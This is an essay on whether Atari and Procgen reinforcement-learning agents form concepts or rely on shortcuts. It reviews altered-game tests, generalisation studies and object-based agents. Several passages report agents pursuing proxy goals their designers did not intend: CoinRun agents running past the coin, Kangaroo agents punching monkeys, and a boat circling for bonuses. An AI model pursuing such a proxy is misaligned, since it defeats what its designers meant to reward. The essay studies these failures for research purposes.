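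We can compare the scores directly, without using percentages. DQN beat the people in 14 of the 15 ordinary games, all except Bowling. The people beat DQN in 13 of the 15 altered games, all except Space Invaders and Star Gunner. In Boxing, Pong and Ms. Pac-Man the two scored about the same, so I wouldn't give those games much weight. Even without them, the reversal is striking, and it can't be a product of the formula used to calculate the percentages.

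The people had some advantages. They always played the altered game last, after nearly half an hour of practice, and no comparison group kept playing the ordinary game. They could also keep learning during the 15 minutes of the altered game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. And they may have known what to expect, since the sample instruction page for Freeway says that all the cars have stopped. A fairer comparison would use each person's first attempt at the altered game, with no warning about what had changed.

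These advantages probably explain part of the human improvement, but they can't explain why DQN went from 27 crossings to none when the cars stopped. The agents had an advantage too, having played for about 39 days while the people played for half an hour.

### Unfamiliar to the network

It is harder to conclude from bad scores that the network learned shortcuts. As with the raised paddle, a change that is trivial for a person may be large for the network. For a network trained only on moving cars, parked cars may be about as unfamiliar as a new enemy.

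Ms. Pac-Man shows that people have this problem too. Human players' scores fell in the new maze, and Blüml and colleagues suggested that the players were tired or had settled on a safe route that no longer worked. The second explanation describes the same kind of overfitting that they criticise in the agents, yet nobody would conclude that the players had no concept of a maze. The new maze also wasn't a simplification by the study's own definition. The agents' scores fell much further, but M-DQN still scored 1,412 in the new maze, more than twice the human average.

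Some of the other changes remove an agent's learned source of points. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb up to her child but also gets points for punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues say that agents prioritise the punching over the rescue. Once the monkeys are gone, an agent that learned to score by punching them has nothing to do. Its score of nearly zero shows that it had learned a different goal from the one the designers intended, much like the boat that went round in circles collecting bonuses. It doesn't show that the agent can't recognise a monkey. Seaquest without enemies probably raises the same problem.

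The result in Freeway might even come from a sensible rule about cars. The player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, and waiting for nearby cars to pass works well as long as the cars keep moving. If they stop, an agent following this rule could wait forever. We don't know that DQN follows it, but an agent that did would be distinguishing cars from empty road, and its mistake would be about how cars behave. In another version, whose name suggests that the cars are stopped at the edge, PPO and M-DQN both made about 40 crossings, more than in ordinary play. With the cars stopped elsewhere, PPO made about 8 and M-DQN almost none. This difference is consistent with the position of the cars holding the agents back.

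### Which changes are informative

To tell whether an agent fails because it lacks a concept or because the change is unfamiliar, we also need to test it on a change that is just as unfamiliar but doesn't involve the concept. HackAtari contains a few such pairs of changes, although Blüml and colleagues don't present them this way.

The best example comes from Breakout. Making every brick red changes a large part of the screen, but DQN scored 144, well within normal variation of its usual 123. Making the paddle and ball red changes only a few pixels, but DQN's score fell to 4. PPO showed the same pattern, scoring 413 with red bricks and 4 with a red paddle and ball, compared with 391 normally. If unfamiliar pixels alone explained the drop, the red bricks should have lowered the scores more.

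This suggests that the network does pick out the paddle or the ball, but relies partly on their exact brightness, since it receives only a grey picture. It therefore passes the test of sorting but not the test of stability. The new red may simply be hard to see in grey, which still needs to be checked. IMPALA still scored 76 points with these colours, so the game was playable, though IMPALA also lost most of its score.

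In Space Invaders, moving the shields one pixel to the right cut DQN's average score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them three pixels cut it to 475. DQN shrinks the screen from 160 pixels wide to 84, so a one-pixel shift is only about half a pixel in the image its network receives. The shields do the same job as before, and a person would hardly notice the difference. Although DQN's normal score varied a lot between games, drops this large are hard to explain unless its play depends on details unrelated to what a shield is. PPO scored 1,533 and 1,158 in the two versions, compared with 1,406 normally, so the weakness isn't common to all deep RL agents. The paper describes PPO's network in two different ways, so it is hard to tell whether the learning method or the architecture made the difference.

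When the opponent in Pong is stationary, every object looks exactly as it did in training, and only the relation between the ball and the opponent is different. An agent that relies on the shortcut should make a particular mistake, which an experimenter could look for. But IMPALA's winning margin only fell from 9 points to 6, so agents don't have to learn the shortcut, even when the training game makes it available.

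DQN can also score higher when a change makes a game easier. In Star Gunner, it scored 235,031 when one kind of enemy stopped moving, about four times its usual score. This would be hard to explain if the network had only memorised screens.

The extra wall in Breakout has a serious problem as a test of Marcus's claim that the agent has no concept of a wall, though it seemed to be the best test. In Gamrian and Goldberg's experiment, a rectangle the size of a single brick reduced an A3C agent's score from 302 to 3, even though the ball flew straight past it. Vicarious's agent might also have failed just because something new was on the screen, whether or not the ball bounced off it. This isn't certain, because the two groups used different copies of the game. But until someone tests the same agent with a solid wall and with a picture of a wall, its failure is good evidence that it can't ignore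 what doesn't matter, and much weaker evidence about whether it knows what a wall does.

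## Whether more varied training removes the failures

A Breakout agent that never sees anything new on the screen can't learn which new things it can ignore. If narrow training causes these failures, as the argument about a paddle at one fixed height suggests, agents that train on many versions of a game should do much better on versions they haven't seen. Several groups have tested this, though mostly with agents other than DQNs.

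### How many levels it takes

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game that can generate as many levels as an experimenter wants. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past pits, saws and monsters to reach a coin at the right end, which gives the only reward. The researchers trained some agents on as few as 100 levels and others on an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels without further training. All the agents learned with PPO, not Q-learning. One set used the convolutional design of the 2015 DQN, and the other used the deeper network from IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels they solved.

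| Training levels | DQN's design, training levels | DQN's design, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

More varied training clearly reduces the failures here, but it takes many levels. After training on 100 levels, the agents had nearly mastered those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 levels to bring the gap between known and new levels under two percentage points, and the network with DQN's design needed about 16,000. Both trained on the same kind of levels, so the network's design must matter too.

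Mazes required even more varied training. An agent with the deeper network and a memory solved 99% of the 16,000 mazes it trained on but only 87% of new ones. The gap closed only with around 128,000 training mazes.

The group then made CoinRun the first of 16 such games in a collection called Procgen. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, report that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, with the game ending at the first failure, roughly as in an Atari game. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. But they did so badly when the levels came in random order that the researchers concluded the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

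That result is worrying for DQN, which trained under similar conditions. The Atari evidence is somewhat less worrying, because DQN kept most of its Breakout and Space Invaders scores when it started from unfamiliar positions.

The closest test of Q-learning in this work used Rainbow, an improved descendant of DQN. Rainbow trained on an unlimited supply of Procgen levels, so nearly every level it played was new. At first it hardly learned anything. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that such varied levels made its updates too erratic, and they got it to learn by averaging the updates over eight copies of the program. It then did much better than PPO in several games but much worse in others. Rainbow also used the deeper network, whereas DQN's original network design almost completely failed to learn when they trained it on Procgen with PPO. So an ordinary DQN may be unable to learn from more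 varied training.

### What a DQN can carry over

The newer Q-learning agents in the HackAtari tests had each trained on one ordinary game, so we can't tell from their failures whether more varied training would have helped. Farebrother and colleagues also used a single version of each game for the initial training, but they tried changing the learner instead of the data. They trained a DQN for 50 million frames with dropout and ℓ2 regularisation, tested it in other modes of the same game, and then trained it for another 50 million frames in each new mode.

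| New mode | DQN, no further training | Regularised, no further training | DQN, fine-tuned | Regularised, fine-tuned | New network, 50 million frames | New network, 100 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Hero, start at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 497 | 4,105 | 1,425 | 5,027 |
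| Breakout, invisible bricks | 43 | 31 | 69 | 96 | 68 | 55 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 926 | 1,034 | 754 | 980 |

Without further training, regularisation helped only modestly. The Space Invaders row is the most informative. A new network learned to score 754 with moving shields, slightly more than the 699 in the ordinary game, so moving shields don't seem to make the game harder. Yet a DQN trained with fixed shields scored only 259 when they moved.

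The benefit was much larger once the network could keep learning. In eight of the nine new modes, the regularised network outperformed a new network that had trained in that mode for just as long. In six, it also outperformed one that had trained there for twice as long. Some of these results are probably less impressive than they look. In Freeway's heavier traffic, a new network seldom reaches the other side, so it seldom gets a reward. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the old weights helped there mainly by making the chicken walk upwards.

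The Breakout results show more clearly what carried over. When the researchers kept only the convolutional layers and reset the rest, the network scored 64, no better than a new one. When they also kept the layer of 512 units, it scored 89, and with all the old weights it scored 96. The useful knowledge therefore can't have been just edge detection in the early layers. However, the scores varied widely between runs, and the network may have kept information about where to put the paddle without having a concept of a paddle.

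As the ordinary DQN continued training in the original Freeway mode, its scores in two of the new modes rose and then fell. It apparently first learned things that are true of Freeway in general, then fitted itself more closely to the one version it was training on. With regularisation, its scores in the new modes kept rising for most of the training. The ordinary DQN's decline is a good reason not to treat 39 days of practice as an advantage when comparing a DQN with people who have played for half an hour.

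Cobbe and colleagues found that regularisation also helped in CoinRun, but that randomly overriding some of the agent's moves during training helped more. Random moves take the agent into situations it would otherwise avoid, so they are also an easy way to add variety.

### Why the best policy in training can fail in a new level

An agent can also fail on new levels because it doesn't allow for its own mistakes. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a game in which the agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture. The agent loses one point for each wrong guess and sees the same picture until it answers correctly.

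Suppose that, judging by everything the agent has learned, a new picture has a 60% chance of being a dress, a 30% chance of being a coat and a 10% chance of being a shirt. Suppose also that the game stops after 20 guesses. There are several ways to play:

- An agent that says "dress" every time loses nothing if it is right and 20 points if it is wrong, so it loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average.
- An agent that crosses off each wrong answer loses one point for a coat and two for a shirt, or 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points on average.
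- An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses does best by guessing at random, with chances in proportion to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It loses about 1.7 points on average.

When Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN on this game, it either got a new picture right immediately or repeated the same wrong guess at every step. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination, did equally well in training and better on new pictures. On the training pictures, all three agents could be certain of the answer and get it right the first time, so training gives no reason to prefer one to another.

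They describe the general problem as hidden uncertainty about which world the agent is in. A limited number of training levels is compatible with many possible games, and what matters for a new level is

expected score = sum over possible games of (probability of the game, given the training levels) × (score in that game)

Ordinary training instead looks for the policy that scores best on the training levels. Even if the screen contains all the information the agent needs, an agent that can't yet read it reliably is in the same position as one that sees only part of it. The problem therefore becomes partially observed, and the researchers call it an *epistemic POMDP*.

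The best policy for this larger problem may not be the best one for any single game. For example, a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo could read a map or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. It can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads one in five maps of new zoos, looking through the windows would work better there. Training on more zoos would help the robot read new maps, but teaching it to check the enclosures would also help it find the otters.

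This affects how we interpret failures in altered games. A DQN that repeats "dress" may have learned fairly well what dresses look like, and its worst fault may be that, unlike an equally confused person, it never tries something else. The same could be true of the agent controlling the chicken in Freeway when the cars are stopped. While the chicken waits, almost nothing on the screen changes, so a network that chooses to wait once will probably do so again. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent also stood still while predicting a high future reward.

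Ghosh and colleagues also tested a remedy on four Procgen games. They trained four policies on different but overlapping samples of 200 levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them into one policy that kept any action at least one of them favoured. The combined policy beat PPO on new levels in three of the games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 mazes, PPO became worse at new mazes than it was before training, but the combined policy did not. So an agent can generalise better from the same training levels. But the combined policy may also have learned better features, so these results don't show how much of PPO's poor performance on new levels came from misplaced confidence.

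### Familiar words in new combinations

New levels mostly test stability, but *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing reuse. Its agent moved around a simulated room and followed written instructions such as "find a toothbrush". It learned with the same method as IMPALA and had no components designed specifically for handling objects or grammar.

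One agent was trained to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift one of the others, it succeeded almost every time. With over 90% accuracy, it could also put an object on a bed or a tray when it had previously only lifted that object. An agent that had merely linked whole instructions to whole sequences of moves couldn't have done this. Lifting was fairly easy to extend to new objects, though, because it took much the same movements in the simulated room whatever the object's shape.

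The word "not" was harder. Each trial put two objects in a room, and an instruction like "find a not box" meant the agent should go to the one that wasn't a box. After practising with six words, the agent chose the correct object in 40% of trials with new words, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. It may have learned "not a box" as a name for the other practice objects, and so gone to the named object when the word after "not" was new. Its accuracy with new words rose to 60% after practice with 40 words and 78% with 100, while its accuracy on the practice words fell from 100% to 91%.

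The kind of experience mattered as well as the amount. Hill and colleagues gave agents the same task of putting objects on a bed in a three-dimensional room and in a flat grid seen from above, this time with only three practice objects. Both agents learned the task almost perfectly with the practice objects. With new objects, the agent in the room succeeded 63% of the time and the agent in the grid 40%. When the view of the grid moved with the agent, its success rate rose to 60%. The researchers think this helped because the agent then always appeared in the same place in its view.

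Another experiment compared an agent that could walk up to coloured objects with a network that chose between them from a single still picture. On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent was right every time and the still-picture network 80% of the time. The agent saw each object from many distances and angles, which amounted to extra training data. A DQN playing Breakout gets almost none of this variation, since the camera never moves and the paddle never turns or comes closer.

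Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their agent was far from perfectly systematic, that they couldn't explain why it generalised as well as it did, and that all of its behaviour could be described as interpolation. This last point makes Marcus's distinction hard to apply here. If lifting an object one has never lifted counts as interpolation, then interpolation can produce at least some of what we wanted from a concept.

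### The diversity hypothesis

If varied training gives a network something closer to our concepts, it should also make the network's internals easier for people to understand. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found features that responded to coins, saws and monsters, mostly in one middle layer of a CoinRun agent trained with PPO. The earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised particular colour patterns, and the later layers were hard to interpret.

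CoinRun varies where objects are, but it draws them in only a few fixed ways and never changes the rules. The interpretable layer located objects, which is exactly what the game varied. This led the researchers to propose the *diversity hypothesis*, that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level.

To test it, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then looked at eight features from each agent and judged how much sense each feature made. The figures below are averages over the agents and the judges.

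| Training levels | New levels completed | Features that made sense |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one took, and its features responded to irrelevant things in the background. Agents trained on more levels finished more new levels, and their features made more sense. With 3,000 levels, the agents already finished 90% of new levels, but only about a third of their features made sense to the judges. Either an agent can generalise quite well with features that people can't interpret, or this way of finding features misses some of the interpretable ones.

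The judgements were also rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge scored the features at 52.5% and the other scored them at 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues themselves call the hypothesis "highly unproven". They also tried adding finer variation to the game by randomly generating how objects were drawn, but their attempts to visualize what the network responded to still produced only clouds of colour. They suggest that the agent could still succeed using simple visual shortcuts.

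The features did at least affect the agent's behavior. When the researchers changed the weights so that later layers ignored the saw feature, the agent died at saws in 12.8% of levels instead of 0.4%, and it handled other dangers about as well as before. Making the saws invisible raised the figure to 32.2%, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting them. This is much better evidence than a high score that the agent had something like a concept of a saw, though it had seen saws in a huge number of places.

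### The coin that didn't matter

CoinRun varies almost everything about a level except where the coin is. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on levels with the coin at the far right, then moved it. The agents still avoided monsters and jumped over pits, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded.

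An agent that runs to the right will often bump into a coin on the way, so the number of coins it collects can hide a failure to look for them. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still had not learned to look for coins. It got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may have come just from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

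PPO also trains a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward and is the closest equivalent these agents have to a DQN's Q-values. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. A DQN trained on these levels might well learn the same thing, since the end of the level predicts the reward as well as the coin does.

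This result and the coin feature that Hilton's group found could both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because the two groups used slightly different versions of the game and different agents. A single network could also detect coins but give them little weight when estimating its reward. Hilton and colleagues point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network could divide the predicted reward between them in many ways. In one error they found, the agent mistook a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin.

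The agent may not have done anything wrong. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and a person with no other information would also have to guess. In CoinRun, people would probably go for the coin, but only because they know from other games that coins are meant to be collected.

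The test is therefore weak evidence that the agent can't recognise a coin, and rather better evidence about what varied training can do. If the coin is always at the end of the level, running to the end and getting the coin earn the same reward, however many levels the agent plays and however much the platforms and monsters vary. Training can separate the two only if the coin's position varies.

Surprisingly little variation in training is enough. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels put it in a random place. An agent that ignored the coin and ran to the end would still get about half of those coins by accident, so it would lose only around 1% of its total reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, and the agent then went for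 coins anywhere in the level. The agent had generalized beyond the range of positions in its training, where the coin was never near the start.

A small amount of variety isn't always enough. When agents were trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze, the cheese was always in the top right corner for some agents and somewhere in a region around that corner for others. The agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. The designer also has to know which coincidence to remove from training. Moving the coin is easy once someone has noticed the problem, but Pong agents had been around for years before anyone reported that they relied on their opponent's paddle.

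### Learning a new game while playing it

One way round this is to vary so much that the designer doesn't have to guess. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team took this approach in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, trained in a simulated world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, which differ in layout, goals and rules. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when the two come close together. The agent can read the rules in some tasks but has to discover them by trial and error in others.

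AdA gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Its weights don't change between attempts, but it keeps a memory of earlier ones that it can use to do better. During training, a program chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. The team reports that AdA could then explore an unfamiliar task, find a solution and improve on it within minutes, about as fast as practised human players.

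This addresses the complaint about frozen weights better than anything in the Atari experiments. It also fits the argument about hidden uncertainty, since an agent that remembers its failed attempts can stop repeating them. Because AdA receives its goal as an input, it could in principle pursue something like the list of new goals for Frostbite, and it is closer than a DQN to the agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem. But AdA is very different from a DQN, with a large memory and a learned model that predicts rewards a few steps ahead. Its new tasks also used the same kinds of objects and rules as its training tasks, so we still don't know how it would do in a game built on other principles.

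AdA's results are hard to reconcile with Marcus's wider pessimism about deep learning, which would suggest that neural networks in general can't handle a task they haven't practised. But the results don't show that the Breakout agent had a concept of a wall.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games released in March 2026, tests language models in a similar way. These models are not Q-learning systems, so even a high score would be only indirect evidence about DQNs. They also learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they see the games, and may pick up concepts like wall, key and door from it. Their success therefore wouldn't show whether an agent can form such concepts from pixels and points alone, however varied its games.

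## Whether building in objects removes the failures

With varied training, a network must learn what stays the same from one level to the next. Lake and colleagues think people start with much of this knowledge, especially the expectation that the world consists of objects that act on one another. If this is what a DQN lacks, building in objects should remove at least some of its failures, and several groups have tried this.

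### Object masks in Frostbite

Davidson and Lake (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a fairly small change to Rainbow, the descendant of DQN from the Procgen tests. They trained it on Frostbite with eight extra pictures for every frame. Each picture was a *mask*, which showed the location of one kind of thing, such as the player, the land, the igloo or the fish, and left the rest blank. A program made the masks from the colours and positions of the pixels, using rules the researchers wrote for this game. The table gives average scores over ten networks of each type.

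| Input | 24 hours of play | 72 hours | 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 2,443 | 6,460 | 9,748 |
| Screen and masks | 2,352 | 8,915 | 14,277 |
| Masks only | 2,428 | 7,612 | 14,698 |
| Screen and a single mask for all moving things | 4,426 | 8,417 | 13,169 |

After a week of play, the masks had raised the score by nearly half. But separate masks didn't help on the first day, when the networks were still well below the 4,335 points of DeepMind's human tester. Davidson and Lake take this as evidence that building in objects won't be enough to close the gap with people.

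The masks did improve stability. Networks that saw only the screen tended to undervalue a finished igloo when the background turned dark, although the igloo looked the same and the networks had seen dark backgrounds in training. When the researchers edited screens to surround the player with animals, the screen-only networks lowered their estimates of future points even if the animals were fish, which are harmless and worth points. Networks with masks raised their estimates for fish and lowered them for crabs. They also raised their estimates for an alien from Space Invaders when it appeared in the mask for edible animals, and lowered them when it appeared in the mask for dangerous ones. This looks a little like reuse, but the researchers had already classified the alien for the network by choosing its mask.

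In a harder test, the player stood on a single floe among crabs, and the researchers added floes that either led to land or led nowhere. The networks hardly distinguished between the two cases, even though the player could escape in the first and was certain to die in the second. Telling them apart requires working out where a series of jumps will end, and a mask shows only where things are now.

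### Cause and effect in Breakout

Schema networks, the planning system from Vicarious, also learn what objects do to each other. The input is a list of entities, which in Breakout were single pixels labelled as parts of a ball, brick, wall or paddle. A *schema* is a small rule about neighbouring entities, such as "if the ball is moving up and a brick is just above it, a point follows". It applies only when all its conditions hold, and several schemas can predict the same event:

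schema = condition 1 AND condition 2 AND … AND (sometimes) an action

event = schema 1 OR schema 2 OR …

If no schema predicts that an object will move, the system predicts that it will stay where it is. The conditions use relative positions, so a rule learned from one brick also covers a brick anywhere else. The learning procedure adds one rule at a time, and only if the rule makes no false predictions in the data and explains something the earlier rules missed. To choose its moves, the system finds the soonest reward that seems reachable and works backwards to the actions that would produce it.

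As a control, Kansky and colleagues gave some of their A3C agents the same information about objects, in 34 extra layers of the image. The scores below are from altered games, without further training.

| Altered game | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and objects | Schema network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle higher up | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
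| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

If A3C had lacked only the objects, the last two columns should look alike. The objects may have helped with the raised paddle and the three balls, but A3C's scores varied too much to be sure. The objects made no real difference in the other two games.

Another test checked whether the agents had learned which bricks cause which rewards. In training, the bricks were placed at random, and six colours earned a point while two lost one. The researchers then put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The schema network aimed more for the good side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference, and averaged 1.6 points with objects and −3.8 without.

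The comparison has weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C in ordinary Breakout, so we can't tell how much its score fell when the game changed. A3C had also trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of a full DQN run. The two systems differ in more than whether they have a causal model. A3C had information about which pixels belonged to the paddle, but it had trained with the paddle at only one height, whereas a schema applies at every height by design.

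### Inferring the rules of a new game

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built much more prior knowledge into an agent called EMPA. It receives a list of objects and their locations. It assumes that objects come in kinds, that each kind moves in a certain way, that something may happen when two kinds touch, and that the player wins or loses when some kind of object runs out. With ten kinds of object, this still allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. EMPA compares possible sets of rules using Bayes' theorem:

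p(rules | events so far) ∝ p(events so far | rules) × p(rules)

EMPA starts with all sets of rules equally probable, so the set that best predicts the events so far becomes the most probable. If two kinds of object haven't yet touched, EMPA plans how to bring them together. It then uses the most probable rules to simulate possible moves, and counts progress towards subgoals, such as fetching a key, as a reward in itself.

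The researchers tested EMPA on 90 simple games with several levels each, and had 20 people play each game. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape. They measured how efficiently a player learned by

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps gets an efficiency score of 0.005, about 1,600 times the 0.0000032 for a player who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than people in roughly two-thirds of them. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow did no better than Double DQN on average.

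Double DQN also had trouble applying what it had learned to a new level. In a game about catching butterflies, it won the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but couldn't win the fifth within a million steps, because the obstacles were arranged slightly differently.

The learning speeds are hard to compare. People usually finished a game within 1,000 steps, and Tsividis and colleagues point out that the deep networks were still making random moves at that stage. EMPA also had a great advantage because the games were written in the same description language it uses for its guesses. Its designers leave open whether it would do as well in games that fit its assumptions less closely.

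Their tests of incomplete versions of EMPA are more relevant to the critics' diagnosis. These versions still received objects and could learn rules, but they explored at random or planned without some of the planner's usual aids. They failed in many games, about as often as Double DQN did. A system that is given objects and can learn causal rules can therefore still do badly if it never tries the experiments that would reveal the rules or can't find a plan that uses them.

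### Recoloured objects and changed rules

The HackAtari tests didn't include schema networks or EMPA, but they did include several simpler object-based agents, all trained with PPO. Among them were SCoBots, which Delfosse and colleagues introduced in 2024 and used to discover the Pong shortcut. SCoBots have *concept bottlenecks*, stages where information must be in a form people can read. One stage lists the objects and their properties, and the next lists relations between them, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball. In the version tested, a decision tree then chooses the move. A person can see which relation led to a move and remove one that the agent shouldn't use.

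*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) introduces OCCAM, which blanks out everything in the picture except the objects. One version leaves the objects as they are, and another replaces each with a white box. The paper compares these with an agent that sees the whole screen in grey, as a DQN does, and one that receives only a list of objects and their properties. The table gives scores before and after each change.

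| Change | Whole screen | Objects only | White boxes | List of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, new colours | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 49 → 47 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 30 → 0 |
| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
| Pong, opponent stands still | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → −21 |

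White boxes protect an agent from new colours almost by definition, since they look the same whatever colour the objects are. The agents that saw the objects' normal appearance lost much less of their score than the whole-screen agents, but still lost nearly half of it in Breakout, so both the background and the look of the objects seem to matter.

In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, masking made the agents more fragile. Masking removes the river from the picture, so the agents had to learn where the banks were by playing. This worked as long as the river kept its usual course. When the river was straight, they lost almost two-thirds of their points, while the agent that could see the river lost 15%.

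In the HackAtari study, Blüml and colleagues found much the same across their 15 main games. New colours barely affected the object-based agents, but most changes to gameplay still caused large losses in performance. SCoBots lost the least, with drops of less than 30% in nine of the games and about 20% over the whole set of variations. Other agents with object-based input lost more, so SCoBots' advantage may come partly from the relations or the decision tree.

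### Following the wrong paddle

The most surprising result in the OCCAM table is from Pong, where an agent that received the ball's exact position lost every point (−21) once the opponent stood still. It did worse than the agent that had to find the ball in a picture. It also lost nearly every point when the opponent was missing from its input list, while all the masked agents won 21–0 with the opponent hidden.

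The list gives the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle as two numbers, and nothing in it shows which one matters. The agent could know where the ball is without having learned that its paddle has to meet the ball.

Blüml and colleagues think the masked agents learned to use the ball because convolutional filters respond to things that are close together, and the ball and the player's paddle are next to each other in the picture when they touch. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three training runs per agent, and some results varied widely. With white boxes, the 95% interval for the margin ran from −2 to 20. The test conditions matter too. DQN lost by about 15 points to the stationary opponent in the HackAtari study but won by about 3 here, where the game didn't repeat button presses at random. IMPALA also kept winning without built-in objects, so objects are neither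 necessary nor sufficient to prevent the shortcut.

### Reward, causal models and narrow training

Narrow training explains the Pong result fairly well, because the opponent's paddle nearly always follows the ball in ordinary play. Earlier work by the HackAtari group found that agents trained on the altered game score as well as usual, so that game isn't harder to learn. An agent trained against both the ordinary and the altered opponent would have to use the ball's position.

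But schema networks also trained on a single layout of Breakout, for half as many frames as A3C, and still managed the other layouts. Narrow training seems to do the most harm to a learner that stores which move to make rather than what its moves do. A system that has learned "the ball bounces off the paddle" can work out where the paddle should go, whatever the opponent is doing. In Freeway, a planner that knew only that contact with a car sends the chicken back could walk past parked cars. But no one has shown this for the HackAtari games. A good test would give the same list of objects to a planner and a PPO agent, train both on ordinary Pong, and then stop the opponent from moving.

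The reward signal is a less plausible cause of failure in Pong, because the points measure exactly what the designers want. In Kangaroo, if punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the child, even an agent with a perfect causal model will punch monkeys. The model would give it an advantage only after the monkeys disappeared, when it could plan a route to the child, provided it had learned that reaching the child also earns points. Blüml and colleagues conclude from HackAtari that reward isn't enough without the right built-in assumptions. The results for schema networks support this, but they don't show that a designer has to supply those assumptions.

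### Objects without labels

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that people supplied the objects. Kansky and colleagues say that what counts as an entity depends largely on the vision system. The Frostbite masks used colours that the researchers had looked up, and OCCAM's objects came from OCAtari, a tool built to find objects in Atari games. Experiments on an agent that receives the ball as input can't show whether a learner can form the concept of a ball from pixels and points.

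The objection is weaker for the simplest masks. The agent that did best against Pong's stationary opponent was given objects on a blank background, with no labels for ball or paddle. In Frostbite, the only input that helped on the first day was the single mask for everything that moves. Davidson and Lake compare this mask to infants' early ability to pick out objects by their motion. A program can detect motion without anyone naming the objects, though it may miss things that stay still.

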